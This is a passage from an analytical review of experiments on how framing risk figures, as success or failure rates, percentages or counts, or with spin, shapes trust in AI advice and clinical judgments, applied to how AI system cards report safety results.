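In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) measured what people did when an AI system gave them bad advice, rather than how much they said they trusted it. In the first experiment, 175 university students, with an average age of 18.5, imagined they were doctors looking for an invented disease. They sorted pictures of tissue samples into positive and negative according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI system displayed a recommended answer. It was wrong on ten of them, always the samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students had already practised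 the task and could see the cells for themselves, so they could have overruled it. They then sorted 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

Before they started, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, which Vicente and Matute rounded to 20% to keep the instructions simple. The two middle columns of the table give each group's error rate on the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

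| What the group read | People | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it | Group's estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 27.3% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing | 59 | 29% | 19% | 22.3% |

The error rates are in the order Vicente and Matute predicted. They conclude in the abstract that stressing the risk of error reduced people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions more than stressing accuracy did, but their tests do not establish this.

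The researchers divided the samples that the AI got wrong into three blocks of five, two from the part with the AI and one from the part without it. In the second block, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group (p = .022), while the "80% correct" group did not (p = .262). There were no significant differences between groups in the other two blocks. Showing that the "20% wrong" frame worked better than the "80% correct" frame would require a direct test between those two groups, because two effects can be close in size even when only one is significant.

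The algebra is short. Let N be the uninformed group's error rate, W the "20% wrong" group's and C the "80% correct" group's. The benefit of the failure frame is N − W, the benefit of the success frame is N − C, and the advantage of one over the other is

(N − W) − (N − C) = C − W

Over the whole AI-assisted part, the benefits were 16 and 9 percentage points, both measured against the uninformed group. That group cancels out when one benefit is subtracted from the other, which leaves the 7-point difference between 20% and 13%. The only relevant evidence is therefore the direct comparison between the two informed groups. The published standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −5 to 19 points for this difference, so the failure frame may have prevented many errors or caused a few.

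Vicente and Matute compared the two informed groups in the second block and got p = .997, which doesn't prove that the frames work equally well. They had adjusted their p-values for the number of pairs of averages compared, which guards against false alarms but raises every p-value. Without the adjustment, the p-value is about .42, which is consistent with no difference or a modest one. The adjustment also created much of the contrast between the frames. Without it, the "80% correct" group differs from the uninformed group with a p-value of about .015, so on that reading both messages helped.

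Most plausibly, any accuracy figure made the students more careful, and the experiment was too small to show which frame worked better. Even the evidence that having a figure helped is not very strong. For half the students, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the other half, a majority of light cells did. This detail was supposed to be neutral, but it had a strong effect on errors (p = .003). When Vicente and Matute included it in their analysis of the AI-assisted part, the overall difference between the three groups narrowly missed significance (p = .068).

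#### Estimates of the AI's error rate

At the end, the students estimated what percentage of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring how often people think a system fails. All three groups guessed higher than the true figure of 16.7%. The "80% correct" group guessed highest, at 35%, although its message implied an error rate of 20%. The group that had read "20% wrong" estimated 27.3%.

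The success frame went with the more pessimistic estimate, the opposite of what the trust ratings in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment would lead us to expect. Vicente and Matute report no test of this gap, and their standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 15 points, so it could be chance. Confusion about the question could also explain it. Estimates in the "80% correct" group varied far more than in the other two (a standard deviation of 23.5, against about 14). If seven or eight of its 52 members had entered the 80 they remembered instead of the percentage of errors, that alone would raise an average of 27% to about 35% and produce most of the extra spread. This is a guess, but readers of safety reports could easily make the same mistake.

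The uninformed students came closest to the true error rate, at 22.3%, yet they had followed the wrong advice most often. Knowing roughly how often the system failed evidently did not stop them from accepting its mistakes. One possible reason is that they formed their estimate only after seeing all the samples, too late to use it. Another is that people can't tell from an overall rate which cases need care, and this AI was reliable on most kinds of sample but wrong every time on one.

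#### A warning without a number

In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute replaced the figures with a general caution. All 198 participants, recruited online, read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. On the samples that the AI got wrong, participants who read the caution made errors 15% of the time when the AI's mistakes were false alarms and 19% of the time when they were missed cases. Participants who did not read it made errors 35% and 24% of the time, respectively. The overall difference was significant (p = .005).

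This result is clearer than the comparison between "20% wrong" and "80% correct", but it concerns a different question, because one half of the participants received an extra fact rather than an equivalent frame. That extra fact is more like the caveat OpenAI later added to its Astra card than a switch from reporting refusals to reporting failures. In a third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people who had AI help still made more errors than people who did the task alone.

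### Any figure against no figure

Earlier work supports the idea that an accuracy figure of any kind makes people more cautious. In Kim and Song's (2020) *The effect of message framing and timing on the acceptance of artificial intelligence's suggestion*, participants solved a problem with advice from an AI system. They read a positive description of its performance, a negative one or none, either before or after making a decision. Participants found the AI's suggestion more reasonable, and accepted it more, when they had no information about its performance. They also found the suggestion more reasonable when the message came before the decision.

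Later researchers disagree about whether the two frames had different effects in Kim and Song's 2020 experiment. According to Hunsicker and colleagues, participants were more likely to accept the AI's output when they read that it had an 80% accuracy rate than when they read that it had a 20% error rate. According to Vicente and Matute, Kim and Song found no difference between the frames, either in 2020 or in a 2023 experiment in which people chose items for surviving in a desert. Kim and Song summarise the 2020 result as a contrast between some information and none, and their abstract does not compare the positive frame with the negative one. One would expect a paper with "message framing" in its title to lead with a clear difference between the frames if it had found one, so Vicente and Matute's account is somewhat more likely. This evidence is too weak, however, to count the experiment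 as showing either a difference or the lack of one.

In both accounts, people relied on the AI most when they had no figure. A likely reason is that many people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so "80% accurate" disappoints them. If so, the effect should depend on the figure. A harmless response rate of 98.76% might reassure a reader who expects a chatbot to misbehave fairly often, but alarm one who assumed that it never does. Nobody in these experiments saw an overall figure that high. Still, for a developer whose executive summaries leave out the rates for harmful requests, as Anthropic's do, deciding whether to print a number could matter more than choosing between two equivalent numbers.

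Two older experiments did find that the frame affected reliance. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues (2005) gave people an automated aid for spotting a target letter among other letters, and whether the aid was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect influenced how people used it. Vicente and Matute do not give the direction or size of the effect. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Septiari and Goedono, in which people accepted a decision aid's recommendations more readily when it was described as "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" than when it was described as incorrect in 2 out of 10. These results are consistent with the expectation that a positive frame encourages reliance, but without effect sizes it is hard to tell whether they agree or conflict with Vicente and Matute's unclear result.

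### Frames without percentages

Developers often describe results in words, especially in summaries. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested a version of this in a driving simulator. Thirty people, nearly all students, each took 16 short trips through fog in an automated car. Near the end of each trip, the car approached a junction, reported whether it had detected someone in the road and suggested braking or driving on. The passenger had seven seconds to accept or overrule the suggestion. The car was right every time for ten participants, 75% of the time for another ten and half the time for the other ten.

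Before each trip, participants saw a sentence for five seconds. In the 75% group, it described either a "relatively high chance" of success or a "relatively low chance" of failure. The other groups saw wording that matched their car's reliability, and everyone saw both frames during the experiment.

The frame had no significant effect on any outcome, including whether people followed the car's suggestion, how fast they responded and how reliable they thought the car was. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.56 after the negative sentence and 3.47 after the positive one (p = .092), a small difference in the opposite direction to the usual framing effect. The car's actual performance had a much larger effect. Trust averaged 4.05 in the group whose car was always right and 3.09 in the group whose car was right half the time.

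Li and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that framing has no effect. The degrees of freedom in the trust analysis imply that they treated the 480 ratings as though each came from a different person, which makes the p-value unreliable. The ten people with the perfect car complied 100% of the time under both frames, so the wording could not have raised their compliance. People who see both versions within an hour may also notice that a high chance of success and a low chance of failure mean the same thing. Finally, every participant could see the junction through the windscreen, so a brief sentence about the car's reliability probably mattered less to them than it would to a legislator reading a system card, who has no other information to go on.

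*The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance* (Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik, 2025) reports an online experiment with 592 people on AI systems that help consumers with electricity tariffs whose prices change over time. The experiment framed two characteristics of the AI, its autonomy and its ability to learn, positively or negatively. Framing learning positively raised trust, which in turn raised reliance. Framing autonomy positively lowered reliance, but not through trust. Neither characteristic is a success rate, so the experiment doesn't test "98% refused" against "2% answered". It does show that trust and reliance can respond separately to framing, and that making a feature sound attractive may lead people to rely on the AI less. In the case of autonomy, people may dislike hearing how capably a machine acts without them.

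### How large the effects are

The outcomes are on different scales, so the comparison uses the standardised difference, d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The values below are approximate and calculated from the published figures. A positive value means the outcome was higher under the success frame.

| Outcome | Experiment | d | 95% interval |
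|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | Hunsicker and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.44 |
| Trust | Hunsicker and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| Trust | Li and colleagues | −0.14 | Unclear, because of the repeated ratings |
| Errors from following wrong advice | Vicente and Matute | 0.23 | −0.14 to 0.59 |
| Choosing a more accurate system | Hunsicker and colleagues | −0.12 | −0.30 to 0.07 |

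Only the competence and trust ratings in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment show an effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is small by the usual conventions, but it could matter when a decision depends on passing a threshold. If half of the people who read error rates trust a system enough to approve it, and trust follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.23 standard deviations would raise that share to about 59%. The experiments do not show whether trust leads to approval in this way.

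Vicente and Matute's estimate of the effect on reliance is about as large as the effect on trust, but the sample of students is so small that the true effect could easily be zero. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 300 people in each group. The older experiments on reliance tend to suggest an effect, but the driving simulator experiment does not. The best estimate is that reading error rates shifts people's choice between systems slightly towards accuracy, though the data are also consistent with no shift.

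None of these outcomes is a judgement of residual risk. A rating of "I trust the system" combines beliefs about how often the system fails with feelings about machines and perhaps about their makers. Someone could give a higher trust rating after reading "95% accurate" and still expect five errors in a hundred cases. The experiments also leave out most of what makes residual risk hard to judge. No one was trying to make the systems fail, there were no safeguards to consider, and participants did not have to weigh a rare catastrophe against many trivial mistakes.

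The experiments that stated error rates used rates from 5% to 25%. Failure rates in recent system cards are mostly lower, down to OpenAI's 0.21% for prompt injection. Framing could matter less at that level, because both versions sound excellent. It could also matter more, because readers may take "99.79%" to mean safe but see from "0.21%" that some attacks get through. The participants were students and people recruited online, who had no professional duty to read the figures carefully and little reason to convert between accuracy and error rates. Doctors and forensic clinicians have such a duty, and researchers have tested them on risks to realistic types of patients.

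## Doctors and forensic clinicians reading equivalent risk figures

Doctors read survival and mortality figures throughout their careers. Forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists and psychiatrists who work with courts and secure hospitals, estimate the chance that a patient will hurt someone. If training protects readers against framing, the protection should show in these two groups, but in most of the experiments it doesn't.

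### Surgery or radiation

In the best-known experiment, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation based on the results of each. Some people read the probability of living and others the probability of dying. In all three groups, those who read the probability of living found surgery substantially more attractive.

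*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* also found that surgery was more attractive when the treatments were named rather than left unidentified, and when outcomes were given as life expectancy rather than cumulative probabilities. Unlike the comparison between living and dying, neither change holds the information constant, so the versions are not equivalent frames. The word "surgery" lets physicians draw on what they already know about operations, and an average life expectancy does not show how many patients die early.

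The physicians in that experiment imagined themselves as patients, so it tested the effect of medical training but not of acting as a doctor. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013) did roughly the reverse. Its 404 participants were first-year medical students in China with little medical knowledge. About half chose a cancer treatment for themselves, and the rest advised a patient.

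In the survival version, of 100 surgery patients, 50 live through the operation and 40 are still alive after five years. Of 100 radiation patients, all live through the treatment and 20 are still alive after five years. In the mortality version, 50 of the surgery patients die from the operation and "10 of the 50 survivors" die within five years. None of the radiation patients die during treatment, and 80 die within five years. A third version gave both survival and mortality figures. The students answered on a scale from 1 (confidently radiation) to 6 (confidently surgery).

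| Student's role | Survival figures | Both | Mortality figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for themselves | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Students advising a patient favoured surgery much more after reading survival figures than after reading mortality figures. The gap was 1.25 points (d = about 0.88, 95% interval 0.5 to 1.25). For students choosing for themselves, it was 0.36 points (d = 0.25), which could easily be chance. Some of the paper's test statistics don't match their p-values, and its statements on whether the two roles differed significantly conflict, so the figures here are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The framing effect was 0.9 points larger for advisers (interval about 0.2 to 1.6), so the difference between roles is probably real.

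Peng, He and colleagues explain this through construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about other people's decisions than about their own. On this theory, advisers should give more weight to five-year survival, where surgery does better. But advisers who read mortality figures favoured surgery no more than students choosing for themselves did, which the theory doesn't obviously predict. A simpler possibility is that a one-in-two chance of dying on the operating table frightens people who imagine it happening to them, however it is worded, while advisers are influenced more by how the figures are worded. Like these advisers, a release committee decides on behalf of other people.

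The two versions are logically equivalent, but the mortality version is harder to use. The survival version gives 40 and 20, so surgery's advantage after five years is obvious. The mortality version leaves out the total of 60 deaths after surgery, so the reader has to add 50 and 10 before comparing the sum with 80. Some of the effect may therefore come from students not adding the numbers. A system card would create the same difficulty if it listed harmful answers by category without a total.

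A lay sample of undergraduates answered almost the same problem in Peng, Li and colleagues' (2013) *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*. They were advising a relative, and showed a standardised difference of 0.42, about half that of the medical students advising a patient. Another item is closer to the choice between reporting 980 refusals and reporting 20 harmful answers, because it described a single drug with no alternative. Students rated the drug 4.36 out of 6 when 70 of 100 patients "became better" and 3.26 when 30 of 100 "didn't become better". The reported standardised difference of 0.64 is more than twice the effects on trust and perceived competence that Hunsicker and colleagues found for AI systems, but it is imprecise because each group had only about 50 people.

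### One drug trial, read by doctors and patients

In *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, Perneger and Agoritsas (2011) tested whether doctors resist framing better than other people by giving doctors and patients the same task. In two postal surveys in Switzerland, more than 1,400 practising doctors in the canton of Geneva and 1,121 recently discharged hospital patients read about an invented trial in which a new drug saved more lives than the old one but caused more digestive side effects. Each person saw the result in one randomly chosen format and said how the new drug compared with the old. The table shows the share who thought the new drug was better.

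| Format | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Mortality reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three together | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Survival and mortality figures are equivalent frames, yet switching between them shifted doctors' responses by 16.5 percentage points and patients' by 15.1. The relative figure shifted both groups' responses more, but it isn't equivalent to the other two because it omits the baseline risk. A doctor who reads only "reduced by a third" has less information, and should perhaps have asked for more before approving.

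Perneger and Agoritsas had expected doctors to do better, but they conclude that doctors are just as prone to framing as patients. That is the best estimate, but it is imprecise. If the formats went to groups of equal size, the 95% interval for the difference between the doctors' and patients' gaps runs from about −10 to 13 percentage points, so training could remove a good part of the effect or even add to it. Among the doctors, the effect didn't vary detectably with age, sex, specialty or place of practice. The two questionnaires also differed slightly, since only the doctors read that the disease was HIV infection and that the result was statistically significant, but this probably changed their overall enthusiasm more than the gap between formats.

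Describing deaths made people *more* favourable to the new drug, because they were comparing it with an old one. As with OpenAI's prompt injection result, the fall in failures (from 6% to 4%) is much larger in relative terms than the rise in successes (from 94% to 96%). A developer could therefore make a new model look much safer than the last one by reporting failures. Someone judging how much risk remains with the new drug may still find "4% die" more worrying than "96% survive", but the surveys didn't test this, so they don't support the idea that failure rates always make readers more cautious.

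The doctors also saw the same difference of two percentage points in two further formats. One was the number needed to treat, the number of patients who must take the new drug to prevent one death, which is 1/(0.06 − 0.04) = 50. The other was a 50% extension of survival. If the death rate stays constant over time, expected survival is one divided by that rate, so cutting the rate by a third increases expected survival by half. About 90% of doctors preferred the new drug when shown the extension of survival, much the same as when shown the relative reduction in deaths. More than 60% called it "clearly better" under either of these relative formats, but fewer than 10% did when shown the survival percentages.

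### Printing both figures

An obvious remedy is to print both frames so that their effects cancel out. Perneger and Agoritsas used the group that saw all three formats as their reference, reasoning that these readers had the fullest information. Its answers were close to those of the group that saw only absolute mortality, so they call absolute mortality the least biased single format. By that standard, readers who saw survival percentages underrated the drug, and those who saw the relative reduction overrated it.

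Averaging the three single-format shares gives 71.3% for doctors and 69.3% for patients, within two percentage points of the results from the groups that saw all three formats. So it isn't clear whether well-informed readers settle on the mortality figures or whether readers blend all the formats they see, and mortality happened to lie near the middle of this set. If the combined version had left out the relative reduction, averaging would have put approval at about 60%, and survival and mortality would have looked about equally biased in opposite directions. The experimenter's choice of which formats to include in the combined version therefore partly determines which single format looks unbiased.

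Among medical students advising a patient, those who read both survival and mortality figures averaged 3.03, about 70% of the way from the mortality group's average to the survival group's. They differed clearly from students who saw only mortality figures, but Peng, He and colleagues found no significant difference between them and students who saw only survival figures. A true average at the midpoint, about 2.8, is still possible, because the observed average was only 0.25 points higher, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.65. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the two frames cancel out, but it doesn't rule that out.

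The wording suggests two explanations. For the operation, the combined version mentioned the 50 who live before the 50 who die, and readers may give more weight to what comes first. It also gave the 40 and 20 survivors after five years, so readers didn't have to do the addition that the mortality version required. The second explanation wouldn't apply to 980 refusals and 20 harmful answers, because readers don't have to add anything to get either figure. The order of the figures might still matter there, and an experiment could test this by reversing it for half of the readers.

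### When doctors make the estimate

The evidence looks more favourable to professionals when they estimate the risk themselves. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues (2022) studied 118 patients in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. For each patient, they asked three doctors and a relative to estimate the chance that the patient would either survive the hospital stay or die during it, with the version chosen at random. Thirty-one doctors took part, and 45 of the patients died in hospital.

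The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who died had been given worse odds than a patient who lived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Relatives scored 0.69 when asked about survival and 0.56 when asked about death. Junior doctors scored 0.80 and 0.82, and senior doctors 0.85 and 0.79. Carneiro and colleagues conclude that the wording of the question affected relatives but not physicians.

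Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. The relatives' drop of 0.13 has a margin of about 0.18 either way, based on the published intervals, so it may be due to chance. More importantly for residual risk, the AUC depends only on how someone ranks the patients. A doctor who lowered every estimate of the risk of death by 20 percentage points under one wording, but kept the patients in the same order, would get the same score. The frame may not have affected the doctors, or it may have shifted their estimates in a way that the AUC can't detect. Experiments with forensic clinicians give some reason to suspect such a shift, because the clinicians' numbers changed even though their rankings held steady.

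### How discharge resembles release

A clinician deciding whether a potentially violent patient can leave hospital faces a problem similar to a release committee's. Treatment has reduced the risk but not removed it, and the clinician must make a yes-or-no decision about the residual risk from evidence that comes in degrees. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* (1993), an article on involuntary hospitalisation, describes the two possible mistakes as holding someone who would have harmed nobody and freeing someone who then turns violent.

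Let p be the chance of violence, V the cost of violence after discharge, and D the cost of holding a harmless person. Leaving aside other effects of hospital treatment, holding the patient is the better choice if

p·V > (1 − p)·D, or p > D/(D + V)

If violence is four times as bad as needless detention, the threshold for detention is a risk of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A committee weighing the release of a dangerous model against the withholding of a safe one could use the same formula.

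The formula contains both p and 1 − p, so it doesn't matter to someone applying it which one the report gives. A less systematic reader might be influenced by the choice, because "a 20% chance of violence" brings to mind a patient who should have stayed in hospital, while "an 80% chance of no violence" brings to mind one who should have gone home. The wording can most easily change the decision when p is close to the threshold. *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (Scurich and John, 2011) examines this choice, which is similar to choosing whether to report an AI model's harmful answers or its refusals. An actuarial probability comes from statistics on similar patients, not from a clinician's impression of one patient.

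Forensic clinicians and AI release committees also face a similar kind of accountability. *Risky Business*, an article on the consequences of predicting violence, describes a forensic hospital where administrators lost their jobs after a patient escaped, even though he harmed no one while he was out. People in that position have good reason to fear a release that goes wrong more than an unnecessary delay. Commercial pressure may well push an AI release committee the other way.

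Discharging a patient also differs from releasing a model in other ways. A hospital can learn how often earlier patients with similar histories became violent, but a developer has few earlier models to compare, and their capabilities differ. A discharge decision concerns one person, while a released model answers millions, so a 2% rate of harmful answers to harmful requests means the model will give harmful answers regularly, not that it has a 2% chance of giving one. People also search for wording that will make a model answer harmfully, whereas strangers don't try to find words that will make a discharged patient violent. For these reasons, a clinician's 20% estimate is a more complete statement of risk than a harmful-response rate, and should if anything be easier to interpret.

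### Probabilities that depend on the form

Clinicians' own percentages do not have a very stable meaning. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave 137 forensic clinicians, who averaged 12 years in practice, eight short descriptions of invented patients. The clinicians estimated each patient's chance of harming someone within three years. They then said whether the patient was dangerous, and whether to force the patient into hospital if he or she refused to go.

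All the clinicians received the same case descriptions, and only the answer form differed. Seventy circled a probability on a coarse scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other 67 used a fine scale that ran from less than 1 in 1,000 through 1%, 2%, 5% and so on to 40%, and ended with "greater than 40%".

| Clinicians' answers | Coarse scale | Fine scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of harm | 41% | 19% |
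| Estimates of 10% or less | 20% | 49% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 33% | 33% |
| Patients to force into hospital | 35% | 35% |
| Judged dangerous, among those given a 20% chance | 2% | 53% |

The average on the fine scale depends slightly on the researchers' decision to count "greater than 40%" as 70%, but that can't explain a gap of this size. Across the two forms, the clinicians agreed almost perfectly on which patients were riskier (a correlation of 0.99 between the average estimates). They also reached the same yes-or-no decisions equally often. Slovic and Monahan infer that clinicians used the percentages as a rating scale, on which only the order of the numbers mattered.

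The point at which the clinicians chose coercion supports this. On the coarse scale, they would force more than half of the patients into hospital once the estimate reached 60%, the seventh of 11 options. On the fine scale, they would do so at 20%, the eighth of 13. Both switches came a little under two-thirds of the way along the form. Under the formula, a 20% threshold implies that violence is four times as bad as needless detention, and a 60% threshold implies that it is only two-thirds as bad. Two random groups of clinicians are very unlikely to differ that much in their values.

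In an earlier experiment with 191 young adults, mostly students, Slovic and Monahan found a larger shift, from 44% on the coarse scale to 12% on the fine one. On the fine scale, the young adults also called fewer patients dangerous (30.5% of cases against 37%) and chose coercion less often (40% against 49%). The clinicians' decisions didn't change with the scale. Experience may therefore have kept their decisions stable, even though their numerical estimates shifted almost as much as the young adults' did. However, each clinician judged only eight cases, while each young adult judged 32.

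Equivalent frames change what clinicians read, whereas here the form changed how they could answer. The effect still matters for any rule that compares an expert's estimate with a limit. Under a rule to discharge patients at a 10% risk or less, a fifth of the estimates would have qualified on one form and half on the other. It also means that an experimenter who asks readers of a system card for a percentage will learn more from the differences between groups than from the percentages themselves. Slovic and Monahan want probabilities guided by data on earlier patients rather than a return to a bare label such as "dangerous", even though the label was stable. They also suggest tying points on the scale to events whose frequency people already know.

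### "20%" or "20 out of 100"

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read summaries of real cases and judge how likely each hospital patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. The answer scale again affected their judgements. The researchers also varied whether clinicians read someone else's risk estimate as a probability or as a relative frequency, meaning a count of similar patients.

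In one experiment, clinicians read either that patients similar to a Mr Jones had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, or that 20 out of 100 such patients would commit one. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up to that experiment, reports that clinicians who read the count were more likely to keep him in hospital. A marketing page by the company Turtl says twice as many refused to discharge him. It is a weak source for the exact ratio, but the direction isn't in doubt. Slovic and colleagues likewise found that "2 out of 10" led to much higher perceived risk than "20%".

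Their explanation is that frequencies evoke more frightening images. "20 out of 100 patients" makes the reader picture twenty people attacking someone, while "a 20% chance" makes the reader picture only Mr Jones, who probably won't. In the formula, the count may leave p unchanged but make V, the harm from violence, feel larger. *Communicating Violence Risk* infers that a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. If so, a system card that describes a harmful answer in detail could alarm readers more than one that only counts it. Some of that alarm would be justified, because the details also show how severe the answer was.

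Information leakage offers another explanation. A clinician who reads "20 out of 100 patients similar to Mr Jones" may reasonably assume that the figure comes from a follow-up of such patients, whereas "a 20% chance" could be a colleague's guess. A clinician who gives more weight to risks based on data would then have good reason to respond differently. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by stating in both versions where the figure came from.

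The contrast between a probability and a count is separate from the contrast between good and bad outcomes. "20%" and "20 out of 100" both describe the bad outcome, violence. If a test told one group "the model refused 98% of harmful requests" and another "the model answered 20 of 1,000 harmful requests", it would change both the format and the outcome described, and either could cause any difference between the groups. Hunsicker and colleagues avoided this by printing a percentage and a matching count in both of their frames. This may partly explain why their effects were small, if the vividness of the counts affected both groups alike. A full test needs four versions, with refusals and harmful answers each given once as a percentage and once as a count.

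## Favourable emphasis in clinical trial abstracts

Researchers have studied emphasis framing, which means giving some true facts more space than others, in reports of clinical trials. Each report opens with an abstract, a short summary that many doctors read instead of the full report. An experimenter can rewrite the abstract without changing the trial's data and see whether expert readers judge the treatment differently.

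### What counts as spin

Researchers normally name a trial's primary outcome, the main result it will test, in advance. If the treatment and comparison groups differ on this outcome by no more than chance could easily explain, the result is statistically nonsignificant, or null. A null result is poor evidence that the treatment works, though it doesn't prove that the treatment is useless.

Spin is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) quotes the most common definition, which covers reporting strategies that, "whatever their motive", highlight a benefit despite a null primary outcome or distract readers from that result. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) applies the term to exaggerated safety as well as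 exaggerated benefit, and includes unintentional cases. Calling an abstract spun therefore criticises the text without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

Abstracts can emphasise favourable results by leading with a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients that happened to do well. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* reviewed 93 heart trials with null primary outcomes. In their results sections, 14% of the abstracts focused on significant secondary outcomes and 11% on significant subgroup results.

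Some abstracts soften the null result itself. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, wrote a plain and a spun abstract for an invented trial of two back pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. In the plain version, they wrote that they "did not find a statistically significant difference" in disability. In the spun version, they used the same estimate to claim that Naranex "improved the pain disability compared with Bulofil". They also wrote that side effects were "less common" with Naranex, because 5 of 63 patients had them, against 6 of 57 with Bulofil. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = .89). An AI developer could use a similarly small difference to claim that harmful answers were "less common" with one model than another.

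Chiu and colleagues collected five measurements of how often abstracts contain spin when a trial's primary outcome is null, and the median was about 60%. In 30% of such trials, the abstract's conclusion had a "high" level of spin. For example, it did not mention the null result or it recommended the treatment anyway.

### Rewriting thirty cancer abstracts

The SPIIN experiment, reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014), tested whether spin affects specialists. *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, a copy of the experiment's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the method. The researchers picked 30 published abstracts with spin in the conclusion, all from cancer trials with at least 100 patients and a null primary outcome. Ten of the original conclusions did not acknowledge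 the null result at all.

One researcher rewrote each abstract without spin, following written rules, and a second checked the result. The new version had to stay within 25 words of the original length. In both versions the researchers removed the names of the authors and journal and replaced the treatment's name with a label such as "treatment A", so that a specialist couldn't answer from memory. The spun versions were the published ones, which means that the experiment tested exaggerations that real authors had written and real editors had accepted. (An account in The ASCO Post, *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, has this the wrong way round.)

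The readers were 300 clinicians who had run or published cancer trials, or reviewed French national grant applications. Each read one abstract, with or without spin, and then gave five ratings from 0 to 10. They believed the survey was about interpreting abstracts in general. The last two intervals in the table are approximate and calculated from the p-values.

| Rating | With spin | Without spin | Difference | 95% interval |
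|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment would benefit patients | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.35 |
| Rigour of the trial | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | −1.13 to −0.05 |
| Interest in the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.08 to 1.47 |
| Importance of the trial | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | −0.9 to 0.2 |
| Interest in another trial | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 0.0 to 1.3 |

The published summary prints the upper limit for rigour as 0.05 without a minus sign, but the p-value of .034 implies −0.05.

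Spin made these specialists somewhat more hopeful about the treatment. The standardised difference is about 0.24, close to the effect of accuracy rates on trust in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment with AI systems. Both averages were well below the middle of the scale, so readers of the spun abstracts still typically doubted the treatment. One end of the interval is close to zero.

The rigour ratings are harder to interpret because they have two possible explanations. Readers may have noticed the spin and marked the trial down for it, yet still come away with a better view of the treatment. Or they may not have noticed the spin. Its common forms in these abstracts included not stating what the primary outcome was and reporting its result incompletely, and a rewritten abstract that supplies those details would look more rigorous even to a reader who had noticed no spin.

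### Changing only the conclusion

The SPIIN researchers edited whole abstracts, so their result can't be attributed to any one part. Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, tested the effect of the conclusion alone. They took five published abstracts of psychiatry trials whose authors had claimed some benefit although at least one primary outcome was null. For the comparison version, they replaced the conclusion with a stock sentence, usually that intervention A "was not more effective than control B" on the primary outcome. They kept the rest of the abstract the same in both versions. If the original abstract omitted the primary outcome or its result, they added it to both.

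Researchers invited 7,040 members of a Japanese primary care association to judge a treatment from a trial abstract, and 567 doctors completed the task. The abstract's conclusion was either overstated or rewritten to remove the overstatement. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors who read the overstated conclusion rated the treatment's benefit at 4.10, and those who read the rewritten one rated it at 4.18. The estimated effect of overstatement was −0.07 points, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.28. The doctors did notice a problem with the overstated conclusions, rating their validity at 3.88, compared with 4.84 for the rewritten ones. About 42% said they usually read an abstract's conclusion first, but more than 60% said they had relied mostly on the results section in this study.

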